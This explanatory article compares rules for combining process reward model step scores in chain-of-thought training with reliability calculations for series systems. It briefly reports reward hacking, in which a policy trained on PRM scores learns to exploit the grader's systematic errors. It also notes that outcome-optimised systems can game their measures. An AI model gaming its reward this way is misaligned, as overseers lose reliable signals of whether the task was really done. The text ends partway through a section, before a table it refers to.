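# Multiplying, Adding or Taking the Minimum of Step Rewards in Chain-of-Thought Training

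## What is a step reward, and why must it be aggregated?

A language model usually writes out its working on a hard problem before it answers, and this working is called its chain of thought. Researchers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to grade the working step by step. The PRM reads the problem and a partial solution and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. These scores, or step rewards, help to choose the best of several solutions to the same problem. They also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to write more of what scores well. In both cases, the ten scores of a ten-step solution must be combined into one, using a function called the aggregation rule. The usual candidates are the product, the minimum, the sum, the mean and the last score, and they can rank the same two solutions differently.

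### What counts as a step

In most work, a line break marks the end of a step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first broad comparison of step-level and answer-level training, split solutions to grade-school problems at each newline and counted the final answer as the last step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained the model that wrote the solutions to put one step on each line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) split at blank lines instead.

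Some methods adjust these cuts. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins a step to its neighbour if it is shorter than 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). AdaptiveStep, a method reviewed in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), places the boundaries according to the model's confidence. Where the cuts fall determines how many rewards the rule has to combine, and some rules are sensitive to that number.

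### Verifiable rewards, outcome reward models and process reward models

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the simple example of adding up the prime numbers below 20, which makes 77. A verifiable reward comes from a short program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with 77, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests replace this comparison. This method requires an answer key or a test, but no learned grader.

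An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a whole solution is correct, so it also works on problems without an answer key. Many ORMs make a prediction at every token, and Lightman and colleagues used the prediction at the final token as the solution's score. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately. If a solution lists the eight primes correctly but adds them up wrongly, a good PRM gives the list a high score and the addition a low one, while the verifiable reward is 0.

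Answer checking also passes some bad reasoning. One model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It reached the correct answer, 12, using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Such cases become more common as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The checkers found faulty steps in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 43.4% on the much harder Omni-MATH.

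The original case for grading steps included an argument by the research organisation Ought, in *The spectrum* (2022), that a system optimised for outcomes will eventually find ways to game the outcome measure. People can instead reward each piece of work for being the right thing to do, even for tasks such as decades-long forecasts, whose outcomes arrive too late to train on. Lightman and colleagues similarly argued that step-level supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses the answer as a proxy for one.

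Some evidence for this comes from small-scale mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one that imitated human-written solutions. The two got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Uesato and colleagues call the reasoning-error figures noisy. They also point out that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network, so this kind of supervision acts on the text but may not affect the computation that produced it.

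### Correctness and value

A score of 0.9 on the fourth step of a solution can estimate either the probability that the step is correct (a correctness score) or the probability of reaching the right final answer from that point (a value score). Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between PRMs proper, which assess the current step, and value models, which predict what comes later. In practice, people call both PRMs.

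Even a correct first step on a very hard problem may have a value of only 0.1, because nine in ten continuations go wrong later. A mistaken step may have a high value if the model usually notices the mistake, or if the mistake doesn't affect the answer. Value also depends on which model continues the solution, so the same partial solution has a higher value when a stronger model continues it.

A step's correctness can be defined in two ways. Uesato and colleagues had people label whether the steps *so far* are correct, so every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels whether a step is valid *given the preceding steps*, which is the strict sense of a correctness score. Under the first definition, the last score already covers the whole chain, and multiplying all the scores would count doubt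 about an early step again at every later step. Under the second, each score covers only its own step, so multiplying them at least makes sense.

A grader trained on final answers can end up judging the steps instead. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet it agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally, and they warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

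### Where the labels come from

Human labelling is the most direct way to get correctness scores, and the most expensive. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), stopping at the first negative step in the main phase. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

A language model can also judge each step. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues describe a grader that writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict. In one example, the grader wrote that cutting a unit cube from a corner of a 4-by-2-by-2 block removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, so it accepted the claim that the surface area stays at 40. The probability that the grader assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the step score.

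Judges without special training are fragile. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instructions could shift a judge's F1 score by 3 to 4 points. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed errors against false alarms. Some judges got stuck in loops or started solving the problem themselves. Fine-tuning on 1,000 written checks whose verdicts agreed with human labels fixed most of these problems.

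Sampling takes people out of the process altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate it as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model finish it several times (they used eight).
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.

The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does. With three right answers out of eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The soft label estimates the step's value, while the hard label is cruder and tests only whether the right answer is still within reach. Neither requires anyone to read the step. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such labels remain anchored to the final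 answer, so they lose much of their usefulness for oversight, because a bad step that tends to lead to right answers still gets a good mark.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, the PRM trained on sampled labels reached an F1 of 40.1. The one trained on a model judge's labels of the same 860,000 solutions reached 46.5, and the one trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick a solution with the right answer out of eight, with accuracies of 65.9% for sampled labels, 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. The accuracy differences are small, and the human labels covered different solutions. Still, this is roughly the pattern to expect if finding errors requires correctness scores while value scores are enough for picking answers.

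A newer method tries to get step labels from outcomes without sampling. The grader in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* labels every step valid or invalid and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and training rewards only the verdict. The step labels are defined to mean correctness, but they receive no direct supervision, so their quality depends on how much a good verdict requires tracking which steps are valid.

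### Ranking solutions and training on them

Best-of-N is the simpler use of an aggregate. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores the steps, and the rule combines each solution's step scores into one number. The solution with the highest number is chosen. Lightman and colleagues did this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. They defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct and computed it as the product of the step scores. Only the ranking of the solutions matters here, so using the logarithm of the product would pick the same one.

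Reinforcement learning needs some vocabulary. The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues an action is one step of reasoning, and the policy chooses it on the basis of the problem and the steps so far. The return is the quantity, computed from the rewards, that training tries to raise. Its standard form is a sum,

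G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In language-model training, as Lambert notes, γ is usually 1, which leaves a plain sum.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the result. A verifiable reward doesn't solve it, since a forty-step solution with one slip gets a single 0 at the end, with no indication of where the slip was. Lightman and colleagues make the same point about training an outcome reward model (ORM). On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong adds little information. Step rewards make credit assignment easier by narrowing down where the error is.

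*Math-Shepherd* used step scores both to rank solutions and to train a model, with a separately trained PRM for each. To rank solutions, Wang and colleagues took the minimum step score, citing Lightman and colleagues, who mainly used the product. For training, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave a reward after each step. The standard return adds these rewards up, so the paper applied two different aggregation rules to step scores based on the same kind of label.

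The choice of aggregation rule has further consequences in training, because the rule then shapes the solutions the policy will write next instead of only ranking existing ones. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's systematic errors. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better.

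### Three solutions under four rules

Suppose a PRM has scored three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has five steps, each scored 0.90. Solution B has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70. Solution C has ten steps at 0.95.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.590 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.672 | 0.70 | 4.66 | 0.932 |
| C | 0.599 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |

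B ranks first by product and last by minimum. If these are correctness scores in the strict sense, the product is the probability that a solution contains no error, and B's one doubtful step lowers its product less than C's ten small risks lower C's. The minimum depends only on the worst step, however many risky steps there are. The sum puts C far ahead, mostly because C is long, since even ten steps at 0.50 would total 5.0 and beat both A and B. The mean removes that advantage, but B's four strong steps can still make up for its weak one.

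If we remove every second line break from C, its ten steps become five, but the reasoning stays word for word the same. If each old score was the probability that the step was right given the ones before it, each merged step has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The product is still 0.599. The minimum drops to 0.9025, barely above A's. The sum drops to 4.51 and the mean to 0.9025, so B now beats C under both of those rules.

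If the scores are value scores, C's steady 0.95 means that the chance of a right answer was 0.95 at every step, and it makes no sense to multiply ten forecasts of the same event to get 0.599. The natural summary is the last score, because it is the latest forecast. The way the labels are made does seem to affect which rule works. *SPARE* (2025) used its own labelling method and found that the last score did best, while the product and the minimum sometimes did worse than an ORM. By the last score, B is the weakest of the three if the 0.70 is at its final step, but the strongest if the 0.70 is at its second step, because the forecast then climbed back to 0.99. None of the four columns in the table can show this difference.

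## How do engineers calculate the reliability of a series system?

The product ranked Solution B first and the minimum ranked it last because its step scores were probabilities. If a score could only be 1 or 0, the two rules would always agree. Reliability engineering, which calculates the probability that a machine works from the probabilities that its parts work, begins with this simpler case.

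### Parts that either work or fail

Huseby and Dahl (2022), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo course text, give each component a state: 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed. A structure function φ turns the component states x₁, …, xₙ into the state of the whole system, which is again 1 or 0. A series system works only if every component works, so

φ(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

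Both expressions are 0 if any value is 0, and 1 otherwise. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, uses the example of a car with just two components, an engine and a transmission. The car runs if both work and doesn't run if either fails. "Series" describes this logic, and the parts don't have to be arranged end to end.

The only condition on φ is that repairing a component never makes the system worse. Among systems that meet this condition, excluding those that always work or always fail, the series system is the least tolerant of component failures. Any other arrangement of the same components works whenever the series arrangement does.

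Nobody knows the states of a machine's components before it runs. Tests can at best give each component's reliability pᵢ, the probability that it works for the whole period of use without repair. The system's reliability h is the probability that φ = 1. If a car's engine has reliability 0.95 and its transmission 0.99, the product of the reliabilities is 0.94 and the minimum is 0.95. The correct value of h depends on whether the two parts tend to fail in the same cars, which can't be determined from their individual reliabilities.

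### Lusser's product law

One formula for h is always exact. It comes from the chain rule of probability:

h = P(X₁ = 1) · P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1) · … · P(Xₙ = 1 | all earlier components work),

where Xᵢ is the still unknown state of component i and the bar means "given that". The order of the components is arbitrary. If the components are independent, the news that the earlier ones work doesn't change the odds for the next one. Each factor is then just that component's own reliability, and

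h = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

Engineers multiply the reliabilities of the components, a rule known as Lusser's law or the product law of series components. Ten parts with a reliability of 0.99 each make a system with a reliability of 0.904, and a hundred such parts make one with 0.366. For a hundred-part system to reach 0.99, each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999.

The name comes from Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) relates a post-war report that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down early in the English Channel, despite careful attempts to use high-quality parts. Lusser analysed the system and arrived at the product law. Accounts of his role differ. Høyland and Rausand describe him as a mathematician who came in as a consultant, while GlobalSpec's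 *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* says he worked on the V-1 test programme at Peenemünde. *History of Risk Assessment*, by Rausand and Haugen, credits both Lusser and his colleague Erich Pieruschka. The multiplication rule for independent events was already centuries old, but using it to explain why a missile made of good parts could be unreliable was new.

According to a textbook passage on the website Technocrazed, the designers first expected the missile to be as reliable as its weakest component (the minimum), and then as reliable as the average component (the mean), before Pieruschka helped them arrive at the product. The story may be a little too neat, but the mistake it describes is large. For a hundred independent parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, the minimum and the mean are both 0.99, while the correct figure for the system is 0.366.

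### What happens without independence

Suppose a factory builds 100 machines, each with the same five parts in series, and each part fails in exactly five machines, giving it a reliability of 0.95. If all the failures occur in different machines, 25 machines fail and 75 work. If they all occur in the same five machines, 95 work. If the failures were independent, some would overlap, and about 77 machines would work, since 0.95⁵ = 0.774.

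The two extreme cases are the limits for any series system. In the general form, which appears in doc.surf's *Fréchet inequalities*,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper limit holds because the system can't work more often than any one of its parts. The lower limit holds because the share of failed machines can't exceed the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, and it reaches that sum only if no machine has more than one failed part. Both limits hold whether or not the parts fail independently.

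| Parts in series | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 |
| 10 at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

In the two shorter systems, the product is close to the lower limit, so an engineer who wrongly assumes independence can overestimate the system's reliability only slightly but can underestimate it by a lot. With a hundred parts, the limits are so far apart that knowing only the parts' reliabilities barely narrows down h.

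In many machines the parts tend to work together and fail together, because they share a climate, a power supply or a maintenance crew. This is positive dependence, and it places h between the product and the minimum. For two parts the formula is exact:

h = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂),

where the covariance Cov is positive if the two parts work together more often than chance would have it. For more than two parts, Huseby and Dahl use a stronger condition called association. Components are associated if any two quantities that never fall when a component improves have a covariance of at least 0. The proof of the lower limit then takes only a few lines:

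1. The state X₁ never falls when a component improves, and neither does the product X₂ · … · Xₙ. Their covariance is therefore at least 0.
2. It follows that the average of X₁ · X₂ · … · Xₙ, which is h, is at least p₁ times the average of X₂ · … · Xₙ.
3. The same step for X₂, then X₃ and so on gives h ≥ p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

Suppose the weather affects all five parts of a machine. Each part works with probability 0.99 on calm days, which are nine days out of ten, and 0.59 on stormy days, so the average is still 0.95. If the parts fail independently on any given day, the machine's reliability is 0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵ = 0.863, well above the product 0.95⁵ = 0.774. The second factor in the chain rule is above 0.95 because the first part having worked makes a calm day more likely.

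Dependence can also make the product overestimate h. The McGraw-Hill chapter mentions a component whose heat affects its neighbour. If the neighbour is less likely to work when the first component is running, P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1) is below p₂ and the product is too high. For two parts with reliability 0.95 each, the overestimate is at most 0.0025, because the product is 0.9025 and h can't fall below 0.90.

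A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components at once, such as a flood, a power cut or a bad batch of bolts. Its effect on the calculation depends on how the components are connected. Huseby and Dahl prove that wrongly assuming independence between associated components underestimates the reliability of a series system and overestimates that of a parallel system, which needs only one working component. Most real systems mix the two arrangements, so the direction of the error isn't obvious in advance.

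Their case study of two fishing-boat engines, from a Norwegian ship certification agency, has an error of this kind. In one design, the boat needs a working propeller and a power supply. The propeller stops if the main engine or its clutch fails, which has a probability of 0.634 over a year. The power goes out only if the main engine and an auxiliary engine both fail, which has a probability of 0.263. The agency treated these two failures as independent and calculated a failure probability of 1 − (1 − 0.634)(1 − 0.263) = 0.730. But the power can't go out unless the main engine has failed, which would already have stopped the propeller. The power supply therefore adds no risk, and the correct probability is 0.634.

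The mistake also affects the choice between designs. The other boat has two main engines, either of which can drive a propeller and supply power. The agency's shortcut gives this boat a failure probability of 0.731, practically the same as the first boat's. Handling the shared engines correctly, with the same component figures, gives 0.507 for the two-engine boat and 0.634 for the one-engine boat, so the second engine lowers the probability of failure considerably.

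### Where addition belongs

Taking logarithms turns Lusser's law into a sum:

ln h = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ.

If a part has a reliability of 0.99, the natural logarithm of its reliability is −0.01005. For ten such parts, the logarithms add up to −0.1005, and raising e to that power gives a system reliability of 0.904. Adding logarithms assumes that the parts fail independently, just as multiplying reliabilities does.

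Engineers more often add failure rates. A component's failure rate λ is its chance of failing per hour, given that it has worked until now. If the rate is constant, the component survives for t hours with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying these probabilities for independent components adds the exponents:

h(t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t).

The system therefore also has a constant failure rate, equal to the sum of its parts' rates. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* includes an exercise to prove this and to show that the system's mean life is 1 divided by that sum.

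The fishing boat's main engine has a rate of 0.000296 failures per hour and its clutch has a rate of 0.0000388. These add up to 0.0003348 failures per hour, which gives a mean life of just under 3,000 hours. The boat spends 3,000 hours a year at sea, so the pair survives the year with probability e^(−1.004) = 0.366, which is one minus the failure probability of 0.634 above.

The rates don't have to be constant. The US Army Corps of Engineers' engineering letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives the sum as valid for any failure distributions the components have. For parts that wear out, engineers add the rates at each moment, still assuming that the parts fail independently. This matters because mechanical parts age, and Huseby and Dahl admit that a constant rate is probably unrealistic for them.

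Adding failure rates also makes it easy to work from parts up to the whole system. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, starts with the ways a component can fail, uses them to find the component's failure rate, and then does the same for assemblies and systems. The total is the same whether the engineer counts an engine as one part or as fifty. The product of step rewards is also unaffected by how the steps are divided, so it did not change when the line breaks were removed from Solution C.

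Small failure probabilities also nearly add. If component i fails with probability qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, a series system of two independent components fails with probability q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂, and the last term is tiny when both q₁ and q₂ are small. For ten independent components with q = 0.01, the sum is 0.10 and the exact answer is 0.096. For a hundred, the sum is 1.00 and the exact answer is 0.634, so the sum is no longer a useful estimate. It is still an upper limit on the failure probability, whether or not the components are independent. This is the lower limit on h from the factory example, written in terms of failures.

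Adding the reliabilities themselves, p₁ + … + pₙ, gives the average number of working parts, which is 4.75 for five parts at 0.95. This average is useful for a system whose output rises with each working part. But a series system works only if all five parts do, and an average of 4.75 working parts is consistent with any system reliability h from 0.75 to 0.95.

### The weakest link

The proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link is true of strength. If a chain's links break at loads of S₁, …, Sₙ, the chain breaks at min(S₁, …, Sₙ). *Coherent System Lifetimes* likewise gives the lifetime of a series system as the minimum of its components' lifetimes. It also warns that the product, which worked for states of 0 and 1, is wrong for lifetimes.

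The chance of surviving a given load x is another matter. The chain holds if every link is stronger than x, so for independent links

P(min(S₁, …, Sₙ) > x) = P(S₁ > x) · … · P(Sₙ > x).

A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so engineers calculate the probability that it holds a load by multiplying the probabilities that each link holds. If each of five links independently has a 95% chance of holding 100 kilograms, the chain has a 77% chance. The chain is less reliable than any single link, even though no link is known beforehand to be weaker than the others, because it fails if any of the five does.

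Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, built a theory of material strength on this idea in 1939. He treated a piece of brittle material as a chain of many small volumes, where the whole piece breaks as soon as one volume does. In its simplest form, the theory gives each link a probability of surviving load x of

e^(−(x/s)^m),

where s sets the typical strength and m is larger the more alike the links are. For n independent links, the exponent becomes −n(x/s)^m. This is the formula for a single link whose typical strength is s · n^(−1/m) instead of s. With m = 10, a chain of ten links has 79% of the strength of one link, and a chain of a thousand links has about half. Bigger pieces of glass or ceramic are therefore weaker for their thickness than small ones, although the material is the same.

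The minimum can be right for probabilities too. Suppose the links are known to hold exactly 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 kilograms, but the load is unknown. If the load exceeds these values with probabilities of 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the links' reliabilities are 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Any load that would break a stronger link also breaks the weakest one, so the chain holds whenever the weakest link does. Therefore h is 0.95, whereas multiplying the reliabilities would give 0.858.

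The two chains differ in what is uncertain. If each link has its own unknown strength, every link adds risk, and the chain's reliability is the product of the links' reliabilities. If the strengths are known but the links share an unknown load, any load that breaks a stronger link would also break the weaker ones, so the chain's reliability is the minimum of theirs. If both the strengths and the load are uncertain, the reliability falls between the product and the minimum. This distinction also matters for step scores.

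### Redundancy

Engineers who can't make their parts good enough often add spares. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, so for independent components

h = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The McGraw-Hill chapter uses the example of a car with front and rear brakes, each with a reliability of 0.99, assuming either pair can stop the car. Both pairs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the brake system's reliability is 0.9999.

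Suppose that one in ten of each brake's failures is a common-cause failure, a leak that disables both brakes. The leak has a probability of 0.001, and both brakes fail separately with a probability of about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008. The brakes now fail together about eleven times as often as the formula predicts, although each brake is as reliable as before. Almost all the risk comes from the leak, so a third brake on the same fluid line would barely help.

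Between series and parallel lie the k-out-of-n systems, which work if at least k of their n components do. If the components are independent and all have reliability p, then

h = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i components out of n. A series system is the case k = n, and a parallel system is the case k = 1. McGraw-Hill's example is a truck with eight tyres that can keep going on any four. With tyres at 0.95, its reliability is above 0.9999. If the truck needed all eight, it would be only 0.663.

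Three sensors that decide by majority form a 2-out-of-3 system. If each sensor is right with probability p = 0.9, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. Voting improves reliability only when each sensor is right more than half the time. With p = 0.5 the majority is no better than one sensor, and with p = 0.4 it is worse, at 0.352.

Huseby and Dahl prove that backing up each component is always at least as good as backing up the whole system. Ten independent parts in series, each with reliability 0.9, all work with probability 0.349. Adding a second complete copy of the system raises this to 0.576. Using the same ten extra parts as individual backups makes each position a parallel pair with reliability 0.99, and the system reaches 0.904. Individual backups do better because two failures stop the system only if they hit the same position, whereas with two complete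 copies, any one failure in each copy stops it.

### Which part matters most

An engineer with money to improve one component wants to know which one. Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, measures how fast the system's reliability rises with that of component i:

Iᵢ = ∂h/∂pᵢ.

For independent components, this equals the system's reliability when component i is certain to work minus its reliability when component i is certain to fail. It is also the probability that component i is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if and only if i works.

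In a series system, a component is critical when all the others work, so its importance Iᵢ is the product of the other components' reliabilities. Suppose four components have reliability 0.99 and one has 0.70, as in Solution B. The weak component has an importance of 0.99⁴ = 0.961, and each strong one has 0.99³ × 0.70 = 0.679. Raising the weak component to 0.71 adds 0.0096 to the system's reliability, while raising a strong one to 1 adds 0.0068. The weakest component in a series system always has the highest importance, but the others still affect the system's reliability. If h were the minimum, the weak component would have an importance of 1 and the other four would have 0.

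A component's importance also shrinks as the other components become less reliable. In a series of ten components, each with a reliability of 0.5, each has an importance of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. Making one of them perfect raises the system's reliability only from about 0.001 to about 0.002, because at least one of the other nine will probably fail.

In a parallel system, by contrast, the most reliable component has the greatest importance, because a component is critical only if all the others fail. If one brake has a reliability of 0.99 and another has 0.90, the better brake has an importance of 0.10 and the worse one has 0.01.

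In a 2-out-of-3 system, the most important component can be the most reliable one, as in a parallel system, or the least reliable one, as in a series system. Component 1 is critical if exactly one of the other two works, so its importance is p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃. The three importances are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.26 when the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but 0.26, 0.34 and 0.38 when the reliabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

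## Should step scores be multiplied, or should the lowest one stand for the chain?

A solution that counts as correct only when every step is correct is a series system, like a machine that fails if any part fails. A process reward model (PRM) that scores correctness then estimates the reliability of each step. Such a machine's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities if the parts fail independently, and the lowest of them if failure depends only on one shared load. Step scores can resemble either case, depending on what the labels mean and why the low scores are low.

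### The chain rule for steps

The chain rule that gives the exact reliability of a series system also applies to reasoning steps. The probability that a solution contains no error is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps are correct. For two steps, this is the definition of conditional probability, and each further step adds one factor. If each score equals the corresponding conditional probability, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps aren't independent. The scores must be calibrated, so that 90% of steps scored 0.90 are correct, and they must be conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

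*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses this rule for questions whose answer requires several linked facts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) begins with the simpler pᴺ, which assumes that each of N steps is independently correct with probability p. At p = 0.99, the chance that every step is correct falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can make the true probability much higher or lower.

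Errors in reasoning do cluster. In the traces behind *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. Only the lower rate affects the chance of a flawless chain, because the higher one applies after the chain has failed. If a step's risk of error depends only on the step before it, 20 steps are all correct with probability 0.969²⁰ = 0.53. The overall error rate would be about 3.3%, and using it for every step gives 0.51, so ignoring even this strong clustering hardly changes the result here.

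The risk of error also varies along the chain. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that, across 14 models, first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. If the risk were constant, they would be most common at step 1, because fewer solutions remain error-free at each later step. A single p for the whole chain therefore fits badly, but a separate score for each step can follow the changing risk.

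The chain rule requires all the step probabilities to be based on the same evidence, whereas a PRM usually scores each step before it has read the later ones. If step 7 derives a negative length for the side of a triangle, an earlier step is probably wrong, but the earlier scores don't change. Step 7 may even get a high score, since it follows correctly from what came before. The product then leaves out evidence that a reader of the whole solution would use.

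Zhang and colleagues accept both the product and the minimum for correctness scores and reject both for value scores. Value scores shouldn't be multiplied because they are repeated forecasts of the same event. Zhang and colleagues object instead that the scores depend on each other, but the chain rule of probability allows for any dependence.

### Labels that stop at the first error

The product fits the way Lightman and colleagues collected their labels. For the most part, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so they labelled a step only if every step before it was acceptable. A PRM trained on such labels learns how often a step is correct when the steps before it are correct, which is the factor that the chain rule multiplies. The researchers chose this stopping point for other reasons, because they wanted a fair comparison with answer-level training and wanted to keep labelling costs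 down.

The PRM therefore learns very little about steps that come after an error. This does no harm if it scores the first wrong step near 0, because the product is then near 0 whatever follows. If it misses the error, it has to extrapolate to score the later steps, because few steps of that kind were labeled.

Labels that mark whether the solution is correct *so far* need a different rule. Suppose each of four steps has a 0.95 chance of being right if the earlier steps are right. The chance that the solution is still correct after each step is then 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. The last score is the chance that the whole solution is correct. The minimum is also 0.81, because accurate scores of this kind never rise from one step to the next. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.60, which is too low because it counts the first step's risk four times.

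Conditional scores also show where the first error probably is:

P(first error at step k) = s₁ · … · sₖ₋₁ · (1 − sₖ).

For step scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 and 0.99, the solution has no errors with probability 0.672. The first error is at step 3 with probability 0.294, and at one of the other four steps with probability 0.034.

A judge can also estimate this distribution directly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe a model, built by their company FuturixAI, that answers one multiple-choice question about which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option. The probability of "none" is the score for the whole solution, so no multiplication is needed. On ProcessBench, this method reached an F1 of 0.764, only slightly below the 0.770 from asking the same model about each step separately. The distribution also gives the expected share of the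 solution that comes before the first error, which is 0.80 in the five-step example. This score is more lenient than the product because a solution that goes wrong late still gets most of the credit.

### How small errors in the scores compound

Multiplying step scores compounds small errors in them. If a PRM understates the probability of every step by 2%, the product over 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364 times what it should be. If it instead scores each of the 50 steps at 0.99 when the true probability is 0.97, the product is 0.61, but the solution is correct with probability 0.22.

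PRM scores seem to be too high more often than too low. Lightman and colleagues' PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave more than a 20% probability that it was. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially on harder problems and for weaker models. They treated the scores as estimates of that chance, so their result doesn't apply directly to the probability that a step is correct.

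Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the expected calibration error of correctness scores, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of steps that are correct. For their own model, the gap fell from 0.073 to 0.011 after they adjusted the scores using 100 labelled solutions. For an ordinary language-model judge, it fell from 0.211 to 0.015. These errors are small for a single step, but if scores close to 1 were always 0.011 too low, the product of 50 steps would be more than 40% too low. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but neither average shows how much they cancel within one solution.

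A distorted product can still rank solutions correctly. If all the solutions have the same number of steps, understating every step score by 2% multiplies their products by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. But if the lengths differ, a 10-step solution keeps 82% of its score while a 50-step solution keeps only 36%. The longer solution would have to be 2.2 times as likely to be correct to get the same score.

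Park and colleagues point out that ranking solutions by a single score doesn't require calibration, because any distortion that keeps the scores in order also keeps the ranking. This holds for the minimum, since the lowest score in a solution remains the lowest, but not for the product. For example, if one solution has step scores of 0.90 and 0.90 and another has 0.99 and 0.80, their products are 0.810 and 0.792, so the first ranks higher. If the PRM gives 0.91 instead of 0.90 and 0.85 instead of 0.80, the products become 0.828 and 0.842, so the second ranks higher. The first ranks higher by the minimum in both cases.

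### Are long solutions really worse?

Every step score below 1 lowers the product, so longer solutions tend to get lower scores. Lightman and colleagues call this a slight bias against solutions with more steps. It is a bias only if longer solutions are at least as reliable as shorter ones. Ten difficult steps carry more risk of error than five equally difficult ones, and a good score should reflect that.

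A solution can also be long because it explains more. One leap with a 0.90 probability of being correct might become four small steps with a probability of 0.974 each, and the product is still 0.90. Multiplying becomes biased against longer solutions when a PRM scores easy steps too low. If its scores never exceed 0.97, ten lines that restate the problem multiply the solution's score by at most 0.74.

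*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) studies the reverse case, deleting a step. If the other scores stay the same, the product always rises, even if the argument needed the deleted step. The table extends Zheng's example with a second deletion, the minimum, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores).

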